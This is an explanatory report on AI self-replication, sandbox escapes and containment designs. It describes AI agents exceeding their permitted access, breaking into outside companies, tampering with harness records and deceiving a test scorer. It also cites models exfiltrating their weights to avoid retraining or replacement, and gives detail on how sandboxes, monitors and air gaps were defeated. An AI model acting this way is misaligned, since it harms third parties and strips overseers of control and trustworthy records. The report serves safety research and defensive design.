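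Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Zhou and Freeman themselves described their tests as simplified. The missing password matters most for isolation, because the model did not have to defeat any access control.

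The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises another objection from critics, which is that the model in control, GLM-5.2, ran somewhere else and installed the weights of a different model, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The result therefore resembles Claude's in the Palisade tests, in that a capable model spread a weaker one. The smaller models in the same study could not yet have continued the chain without the larger one.

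The table compares what each model installed and what stood in its way.

| Test | Model that did the work | Weights it installed | Barrier at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Qwen2.5-32B | Its own | None |
| Air and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | A login, with a planted flaw that gave a way round it |
| Air and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | The same |
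| Guan and colleagues | An open-weight model from 2025 | Its own, if the target had a suitable processor | Ordinary access controls, with planted flaws |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | None, since the machines needed no password |

Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models (up to 30 billion weights) would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. In early December, a few weeks before that deadline, nobody appeared to have reported such a result.

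Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that falls under their limit, had already copied itself before they made the prediction. In May it broke into a chain of servers and copied its weights to each. Those servers had data-centre processors, so the model did not have to run on cheap, unfamiliar hardware. The prediction is therefore mostly about the range of machines on which small models can reproduce. That range matters because there are far more television boxes than servers with spare processors, and many of the boxes are badly secured.

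Even a large outbreak on such devices would have little computing power. The researchers estimated that two million devices, about the peak size of a real network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf, would have about as much computing power as 40 data-centre processors. They expected the outbreak to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days. The main danger is that it would be hard to remove, because no single company could switch it off and shutting down one building would not stop it. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

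### Ability and inclination

All the tests described so far were designed to measure whether a model could copy itself, and in the recent ones researchers explicitly told it to spread. Being able to copy itself is different from being inclined to, since a capable model might never try unless someone asked, and a model that tried at the first opportunity might fail.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang and colleagues studied whether models are inclined to copy themselves. They gave 21 models control of a cluster of machines and assigned them realistic tasks for which some copying could be legitimate. Under operational pressure, more than half of the models tended to make more copies than the task required.

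This result is worrying, but it does not have to mean that the models wanted to survive. An agent could make more copies than it needs for reasons similar to those that lead a nervous engineer to rent too many servers to keep a website running. The reason matters to an operator who has to find the extra copies, since an agent that has misjudged its workload has no reason to hide them. For an operator who relies on isolation, it matters less, because the copies take up processors and need shutting down either way.

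In tests that Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published in February 2026, agents also copied themselves within a cluster they already had access to. An air gap around the cluster would not have prevented these copies or those in the study of 21 models, because the operators had given the agents authority over the machines as part of their work. To prevent such copies, an operator would have to restrict what each agent could do inside the isolated system, for example by capping the number of instances it could start.

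Other experiments suggest that a model's inclination to copy itself depends heavily on circumstances. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), as described by Air and colleagues, trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to send out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent under control conditions. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that some leading models tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned of plans to replace them.

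Researchers designed these situations to provoke an attempt. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations by the end of 2025, even though the models' ability had risen steeply. This is some reassurance about the models it tested, but ordinary work can also provoke an attempt, since developers replace models and services come under heavy load.

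The explicit instructions in the other experiments are therefore a serious weakness for predicting what models will do by themselves, but they matter much less for assessing the risk that a person will start a worm on purpose. That person would give the same instructions, and could use an open-weight model already trained not to refuse.

### How far the results carry over to real networks

Planted flaws made the experiments easier than many real attacks. The Palisade targets each had one simple flaw, and their login details were stored in places where real applications rarely keep them. In the worm experiment every machine had a flaw, whereas a real company would also have well-protected machines, so the worm's average of 62 per cent is not a forecast for a real network.

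However, the planted flaws were of common kinds, and models have also found flaws that nobody planted, as Mythos did when it escaped from its sandbox. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since the Palisade tests. The use of planted flaws is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it gives little reason to expect that a well-maintained network would stop every attempt.

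The Palisade agents also had help finding their targets. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that an agent can reach and break into and that have enough processors. In their experiment, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded with about one target in three, so it would need to find about three such targets to make one copy on average. If each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average, the population dies out, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person.

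Nobody defended the target networks, which may have mattered more than the planted flaws, because copying a large model is conspicuous. The files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B totaled about 119 gigabytes, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Even spread over a full hour, the transfer would have averaged more than 260 megabits a second. A defender could also notice the heavy processor use once the new copy started running.

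A transfer of that size would stand out at a dentist's office, but less at an AI company, which moves model files between its machines every day. Smaller models produce less traffic, though even a compressed one is usually several gigabytes, an unusual amount for a television box to send. 量子位 lists monitoring by internet providers among the defences against a worm on household devices.

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is enough time for 240 rounds of copying at one hour per copy. The worm would probably run out of suitable machines long before then, and a developer that watched its own weights closely should detect an intrusion much sooner.

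But a defender who notices the traffic and cuts it off is monitoring the system, which goes beyond isolation alone. A fixed limit on how much data can leave the enclosure would count as isolation, because it works even when nobody is watching.

### What the tests say about isolation

None of these studies ran the same agent with and without a barrier between it and the target. The researchers deliberately connected the machines to see what a model would do with the connection. The studies' success rates therefore apply only where a route already exists, and are almost no help in estimating how likely an agent is to create one.

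The hosted models did not copy their own weights, but the researchers did not ask them to try, so this is limited evidence that keeping the weights on separate servers prevents copying. Agents that work on a company's own systems would need a separate test.

The developer of an open-weight model has already published its files, so the useful barriers are on the machines where a copch might be installed. Their owners have to fix security flaws, set passwords and control who can use the processors. This moves the work of containment from one developer to millions of owners, many of whom have never thought about the security of connected devices such as televisions. Governments can help by regulating manufacturers. Britain, for example, has banned weak default passwords on connected devices.

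Guan and colleagues had built a working worm and needed to keep it off the internet. They ran it only inside virtual machines and put every barrier in the software and servers outside them. One layer blocked outgoing traffic unless a rule allowed it. Another supplied stored copies of software packages, so that the worm could install what it needed without an internet connection. A third blocked other ways out through the servers themselves, and a fourth was meant to stop the worm from running by accident anywhere else.

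The researchers placed the barriers outside the machines the worm controlled because they assumed it could alter anything inside them. On several occasions, after a failed attack or a failed attempt to copy itself, the worm rewrote part of its own code, sometimes to get round security controls on the machine. A barrier that depended on the worm's code staying unchanged would have been unreliable.

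The worm's task was to spread through the simulated company, so the experiment did not measure how well the outer barriers would withstand a determined attempt to escape. Automatic checks monitored the barriers and repaired them if something changed, so the design did not rely on isolation alone. The worm spread inside the enclosure as intended, making about 20 copies in an average run. To prevent those copies, the researchers would have had to isolate the 33 machines from one another.

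## Sandboxes tested and breached, 2024–2026

Guan and colleagues kept their worm inside virtual machines, which imitate complete computers. Many developers run agents in containers instead, because containers need less memory and start faster. But a container shares its kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, so a flaw in the kernel or a careless setting can let a program escape.

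The AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well agents can break out of containers. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes its 18 scenarios, which cover the kernel, the software that runs each container and the software that manages groups of containers. AISI put every container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escaped its container was still inside the virtual machine. AISI told the agents to escape, and they proved they had by retrieving secret text called a flag.

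The most advanced models reliably escaped from containers that had common configuration mistakes, such as unnecessary privileges. Developers can easily make these mistakes in quickly built tools and prototypes. The largest models also solved some intermediate scenarios, which required several steps or knowledge of a particular published flaw. No model solved the hardest scenarios, which AISI estimated would take an experienced security professional one to two hours.

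Larger models did much better than smaller ones, and all of them did better with more tokens to reason with. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. AISI capped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, so the results may understate what an agent with a higher limit could do.

Every successful escape relied on a previously disclosed flaw. An operator who installed updates promptly and avoided common mistakes would have closed the routes these models took. But this is weak evidence that a well-maintained container would have stopped them, because AISI built the public scenarios around known kinds of flaw, and a model that could escape easily did not need to find a new flaw. While AISI was developing the test, one model escaped by a route the designers had left open by accident.

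By December 2026, the best models could get through much stronger defences. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and deliberately left no way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

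Several conditions favoured the models in the December test. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test measured how well they could move through a network, rather than whether they could leave a sandbox. But an agent that leaves its sandbox usually reaches a company network next, as happened in an earlier incident at OpenAI.

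### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI published a technical report tracing the problem to the spring. OpenAI had relied on several assumptions about its test environment, and nearly all of them failed.

On 26 May, agents in OpenAI's sandboxes reached websites by exploiting a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI had assumed this would keep agents from reaching the internet. But the company let the sandboxes contact the server because some tasks need extra software, and the server was connected to the internet to fetch packages.

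OpenAI also assumed that agents working on separate tasks would stay separate, but they shared the package server. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The agents could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write to the server. Lampson had described this kind of leak through shared resources.

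Staff saw warning signs several times. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, objects that the team neither halted the work nor told its superiors. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents using the server to communicate and move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

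The agents used the server so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Investigators then discovered the administrator-level break-in, and OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and started a clean replacement. This also erased the message board, whose significance the leaders of the response did not yet understand. Security tests resumed on 7 July, on the assumption that the repairs were enough. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw, and by that evening they had a new message board.

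The earlier leaks may have made the July agents harder to contain. The internal research model behind the incident, which OpenAI never meant to release, was in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings during training and had sometimes earned rewards by doing so. A leak that looked harmless in May could therefore have taught the model habits it used against the sandbox in July.

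Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, conducted an outside investigation of the July activity. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

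On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the package server instead. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins already exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other data.

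Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. It had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The alert was about unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents took full control of a research cluster the same day. OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced its role on 21 July.

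OpenAI already had software that scans models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's open test environment

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Axios later corrected its story to clarify that the models had not "escaped".

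Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it found and compromised a real website with the same name. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before it was removed about an hour later. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the system as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

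In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. It later concluded that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the internet was real. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much as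 before until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model continued the attack in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

### Other cases

In a milder case from 2024, OpenAI reported in its o1 system card that the target of a capture-the-flag security exercise had failed to start, and that the model had used a misconfigured part of the test system to get the flag anyway. In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team at Alibaba reported that an agent in training had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, although its task required neither.

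Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes an early version that escaped from a sandbox and contacted the researcher in charge, as instructed. It then posted details of its method online without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused a different unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing website. Axios also reported this. AISI also had an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5.

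The most recent case came to light in November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that an internal OpenAI model lost its permitted connection, wrote its own networking software and probed nearby cloud services to try to reach the internet.

### Configuration errors and unknown flaws

Anthropic's breaches happened largely because careless engineers had left security gaps. The environment was not set up as Anthropic had intended, and in the three cases it first reported, the models got into other people's systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environment had been offline.

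This explanation fits OpenAI less well. Its agents exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in the package server and two more at Hugging Face, and engineers can't fix an undiscovered flaw by correcting a setting. OpenAI also had a chance to fix its mistakes in early July, when it rebuilt the server and closed the known routes, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

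Ordinary mistakes made the incident worse. OpenAI had given many agents the same login, and staff allowed a test to continue after an alert. On 19 July agents took control of a machine through a publicly known kernel flaw. But the most important weakness was that the design let sandboxes contact a complicated package server, which could contact the internet. OpenAI had accepted that connection because agents needed to install software, and it had judged the risk by what it then knew about its models. This was an example of the usefulness dilemma. The engineers could not have fixed unknown flaws in the server, but they could have kept agents away from it, and OpenAI removed it from the test environment after the incident.

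The agents also gained a great deal from working together. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time. For example, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated an attack on Hugging Face that an agent running on the internal model had already worked out. When the barriers between agents failed, one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others get past the remaining barriers, so a sandbox strong enough for one agent may be too weak for a thousand that can communicate.

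### Why the agents left

OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, whereas in many older arguments about boxing, the AI wanted freedom or needed power in the outside world for its own plan. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag. Its creators think some tasks may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

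The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without exploiting the programs. But some had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have passed days earlier by submitting the flag it already had.

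Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 of OpenAI's agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Each recruit could have several motives, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
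| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These results support one assumption in the older dilemma about useful boxes, that leaving would serve the AI's goals. Leaving appeared to serve these agents' goals, although they only wanted a passing score. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected logins and access that might be useful later. A hard enough task can apparently give a persistent agent a reason to leave, even if it has no interest in freedom.

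Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed their sealed room to remove an agent's reason to act on the outside world. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, could act on the outside world during their runs and believed that what they found there would improve their scores, so their interest in the score offered no protection once the sandbox leaked.

Unlike the prisoner in Vinge's story, the agents also had no gatekeeper to persuade, because no human had to approve their access to the internet. They did persuade each other. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but went ahead when another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Others joined experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results might help the group. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation.

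Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulative. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Anthropic likewise found no evidence that its models had goals beyond their exercises. The Alibaba case fits less well because mining cryptocurrency didn't help the agent do its task. A reward for using tools might have indirectly encouraged the mining, though.

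A motive that comes from a task may be easier to remove than a desire for freedom. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, but these changes did not make the sandbox any stronger.

### Copying and self-study in the incident reports

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported that a model had copied its own weights. Anthropic examined three of its incidents closely and found that the models kept trying to solve their exercises throughout, which makes it unlikely that they tried to copy themselves unnoticed. OpenAI's published account is less conclusive because OpenAI did not say whether the agents ever reached any weights. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the question either, because they had agreed not to examine how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's systems.

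By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator control of a research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The cluster supported the agents' virtual machines, and in the hosted layout the model weights would normally be elsewhere. OpenAI later moved the main model's weights into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. OpenAI might have done this even if the agents had not come close to the weights.

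The agents had little need to copy themselves, because OpenAI had already launched tens of thousands of them. One of the first agents on the message board passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then coordinated projects involving hundreds of others. By passing on notes, agents could continue work beyond a single run without anyone moving weights. Agents also installed remote-control programs on Hugging Face's servers, but these only carried out commands and contained no model. Like the worm copies without weights, they depended on a model running elsewhere.

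The published accounts of the incidents also describe no agent that examined its own weights or its neural network's design. OpenAI's agents did study the systems around them, trying to find out why their containers sometimes reset, how their actions were recorded and which command started the scorer. Some broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that carried out their commands, so that the record showed one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total.

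That software was part of the harness, so the agents had studied and altered part of their own system, though not the model itself. They had to leave their containers to alter it, so a stronger sandbox could have stopped them. They learned other things without leaving, by watching how their containers behaved and asking other agents whether they had seen the same behaviour.

Anthropic's internal model tried to learn about its situation by testing at length whether the internet it could reach was real. At first it concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, because it had to reconcile a working connection with its operators' false statement that it was offline. Telling a model that it is isolated is a poor substitute for isolating it, and here the false statement gave the model an excuse to continue.

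### Sandboxes that held

METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for sandboxes, because it combines escapes with other misconduct and leaves out runs in which nothing went wrong, which developers rarely report.

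Anthropic's first review comes closer to providing a rate. The three incidents involved six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure the chance that a sandbox fails, since an environment could have been online without the model attacking anyone. Nor does it measure the chance that a model with an open connection will misuse it, because Anthropic chose runs in which it thought Claude could have gained internet access, and many of them may have had no connection.

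Some breaches also go unnoticed, so there may be more than the known cases. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in late May, about eight weeks before the company understood what they were doing. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. A count made at the start of July 2026 would have missed most of the breaches described here.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was detailed, but it could have missed things. OpenAI limited the dates they could examine, excluding the leaks in May and the attack on its own cluster in late July. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. There was far too much text for them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed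 if it had.

Some barriers worked, according to accounts of the incidents. Hugging Face's access controls stopped one GPT-5.6 Sol agent from reading more of the company's secrets. Modal, a cloud company, said its isolation held when agents broke into a program that a customer was running there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection on 9 July, but that agent got around them through the package server. An air gap might have stopped it, but all the breached sandboxes ran on machines with a network connection to something else.

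## The designs, costs and track record of stronger isolation

The sandboxes that failed in 2026 were ordinary commercial ones. Armies and intelligence agencies have kept secrets on isolated computers for decades, and AI companies could adopt their methods. The main barriers, from innermost to outermost, are virtual machines, one-way links, air gaps and shielded rooms. Each closes routes that the barriers inside it leave open, but works only if people maintain the conditions it assumes.

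### Virtual machines and verified kernels

A virtual machine is an imitation computer that runs on a real one. Software called a hypervisor controls what the virtual machine can reach on the real computer, such as its files, network connections and firmware (the software built into hardware). An agent that takes over the virtual machine's operating system still has to get past the hypervisor, so the barrier holds only if the hypervisor has no flaw the agent can exploit.

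In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) reported critical flaws from the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined. They thought people could probably fix the flaws that a human could easily find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to withstand an attacker more intelligent than a human. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues had reported that graphics processors, on which most large models run, had very complex firmware and shared memory with the host computer, but lacked the protections that ordinary processors have.

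Even a perfect hypervisor allows whatever connections its owner has permitted, such as the one to OpenAI's package server.

One way to deal with software flaws is to prove that a program has none. seL4 is a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code, small enough for Australian researchers to complete such a proof in 2009. The computer-checked proof shows that the code always does what its specification describes, which rules out the programming errors that usually let an attacker take over a kernel. Later proofs showed that a suitably configured seL4 system prevents one compartment from altering or reading another's data. In a US military research programme, security testers given full control of one compartment on an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break out of it.

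These proofs assume that the hardware works as its makers describe, but some hardware doesn't. Researchers have corrupted a computer's memory just by running calculations that disturb its chips. The secrecy proof also leaves out information that leaks through how long operations take. Most drivers and applications run outside the kernel, so the proofs don't cover them either.

seL4 enforces the permissions that people configure, so if engineers let an agent use a package server, seL4 will correctly allow that access. A verified kernel could have stopped escapes that relied on kernel flaws, but it would have given little protection against the flaws in OpenAI's package server.

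### One-way links

A one-way link is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, for example with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. An inward link lets operators send documents to an AI and helps to prevent copying outward, because the AI's weights cannot leave through the link. An outward link lets the AI send out answers and activity logs, and it helps to prevent study that uses new outside information, because new research papers cannot reach the AI through the link.

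An AI that answers questions from outside needs data to travel both ways. Two one-way links in opposite directions restore two-way communication, although operators can inspect each direction separately. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) points out that internet access can hardly be read-only either, because a computer has to send a request to get a page. He suggests giving the AI a stored copy of the internet instead.

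Incoming data can do harm even when nothing can leave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding all outside data in a physically separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing anything suspicious. The screening is meant to catch text or images designed to corrupt a model or turn it against its operators. The paper describes reliable detection of such material as an unsolved research problem.

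### Air gaps and their record

An air gap blocks remote attacks and ordinary file transfers, provided that nobody adds a connection or carries data across by hand.

The best-known breach of an air gap was by Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It infected computers that controlled centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, even though they had no internet connection. It apparently got in on removable drives that people plugged in without knowing what was on them. It then damaged centrifuges while showing the plant's operators normal readings. A worm on a flash drive had already got into classified US military networks in 2008.

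Stuxnet's makers, who almost certainly worked for governments, were trying to get software into the isolated plant at Natanz. They didn't need to get anything out, because the software carried its instructions with it. An AI copying itself to the outside would need to get data out. The Natanz case is still relevant, because staff who carry drives in usually carry them out too, and a portable drive can now hold a terabyte or more. But it is little help in estimating how often air gaps fail, because governments rarely announce breaches of their secret networks and outsiders don't know how many of these networks have never been breached.

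Researchers have also shown that computers with no network connection can leak data through physical side effects such as radio emissions. This leakage is slow, which is a real protection for model weights because the files are large. It also usually requires a compromised machine inside, and someone outside to receive the signal. The first requirement is less reassuring when the untrusted program is an AI that the operators installed themselves.

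### Shielded rooms

Shielded rooms are meant to stop this kind of leakage. Metal in the walls blocks radio signals, and filters on the power supply stop anyone from using the computers' electricity use to learn what they are doing. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that hardly anyone outside the armed forces used this technology.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a draft plan for bringing stronger isolation to AI companies. SL5 is the highest of five security levels defined in a 2024 report on securing model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The report also lists 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as enough against amateurs, level 3 against criminal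 gangs or insiders, and level 5 against a government that has made the company a priority target. According to the talk, some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They propose an air-gapped network in windowless, shielded rooms. No wireless devices may enter, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The network may cover several sites, joined by links that pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. The draft leaves open whether long-distance links can be safe against governments, and whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

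This network contains smaller air-gapped areas called weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there. AI-written experiments run elsewhere in the network, on confined machines with few privileges. If an agent tried to start a second copy of itself inside an enclave, the obstacle would be the signed-code rule, because the walls and air gap don't separate the enclave's computers from each other.

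The design includes nothing to prevent self-study. A main intended user is a company close to fully automating AI research, so the models inside would study systems like themselves as part of their work. The draft treats models that might try to send out their own weights as a threat, but leaves measures aimed specifically at them to later versions. For now, it relies on the overlap between those measures and defences against spies.

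### Requirements for a test container

In 2016 Babcock and colleagues set out what a container for testing AGI should do:

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| No unintended channels | The AI interacts only with what its developers have chosen. |
| Trustworthy records | Logs and debugging tools show what the AI really did. |
| Reliable checks | The AI cannot remove its tripwires or examine them in detail. |
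| Reproducibility | Developers can repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result. |
| Secure reset | Developers can restore the hardware to its original state after a test. |
| Separate tests | Experiments running on the same hardware cannot communicate. |

An air gap helps with only the first of these six requirements. No software available at the time met them all, but the researchers thought engineers could build a suitable container mostly from existing tools. The tools would be layered so that a flaw in one would not expose the whole system.

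The paper explained the need for such a container with the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, and so can set the score to the largest number the game can store. An AGI rewarded for its score might do the same, then look for flaws in the software around the game to raise its score further. The paper predicted that AIs under test would want to pass and to take control of the test environment to gain information, which was a good description of OpenAI's agents ten years later.

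The 2017 guidelines focus more on what the AI knows. They suggest withholding books on psychology and security, manuals for the hardware and software the AI runs on, and details about the researchers. Babcock and colleagues thought this was feasible because researchers control everything a contained AI learns from. Researchers have much less control over what a language model learns when it is trained on a large part of the web. Babcock and colleagues also accepted that an AI able to experiment might work out its surroundings without manuals, as people worked out theirs.

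### Defence in layers

Turchin combines more than 50 ideas about containment into a scheme based on nuclear power stations. A reactor's design makes a runaway reaction unlikely, control systems stop one that begins, a concrete building contains what escapes, and an exclusion zone limits the harm if the building fails. His scheme for AI has four corresponding levels:

1. a design that makes the AI inherently safer
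2. limits on its abilities, with automatic shutdown if it turns against its operators
3. isolation from the outside world
4. emergency measures against an AI that has escaped

Isolation is only the third level. Turchin writes that if people ever need the box, they have most likely already failed, and he guesses that the box would have about a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

The second level is more relevant to self-study. Turchin would store the AI's source code where the AI cannot read it and withhold literature on AI theory. He would also set alarms for unusual memory use, because he expects an AI that builds a model of itself to need more than twice the computing power. Such an alarm might catch an AI running a full copy of itself, but it would miss one that reasoned about its own design while doing ordinary work. He also observes that an AI without access to its own code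 cannot copy itself onto the internet. Hiding the code from the AI inside the box can therefore hinder both copying and some kinds of self-study.

The case for many layers is partly arithmetic. If four layers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. Even thirty weak measures that each fail 90 per cent of the time would all fail only about 4 per cent of the time, if they too were independent.

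But the calculation depends heavily on the layers failing independently. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI has a skill that defeats every layer, such as a talent for persuading the staff who run them all. The overall chance of failure is then at least 5 per cent, however many layers the designer adds. Turchin discusses a similar objection, that a capable enough agent may get through every stage, and concludes that his scheme would not hold a superintelligence. He recommends using it to keep an AI of roughly human ability from becoming one.

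### Limits on outgoing data

Large models are stored in unusually large files, which helps defenders. Karvonen (2024) notes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that stolen weights must leave a data centre either physically, perhaps on a hard drive, or through its internet connection. If guards reliably stop physical theft, a low enough limit on outgoing data could make theft over the internet impractically slow.

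The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the rate in bits per second. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at one megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The table assumes one byte per weight and includes a fast office connection for comparison.

| Maximum outgoing rate | 27 billion weights (27 gigabytes) | 1,000 billion weights (1 terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
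| 1 gigabit per second | 4 minutes | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 2.5 days | 93 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 250 days | 25 years |

At ten kilobits per second, the larger model would be obsolete before the transfer finished. At one megabit per second, it might still be useful by then. The smaller model would take about three days to transfer.

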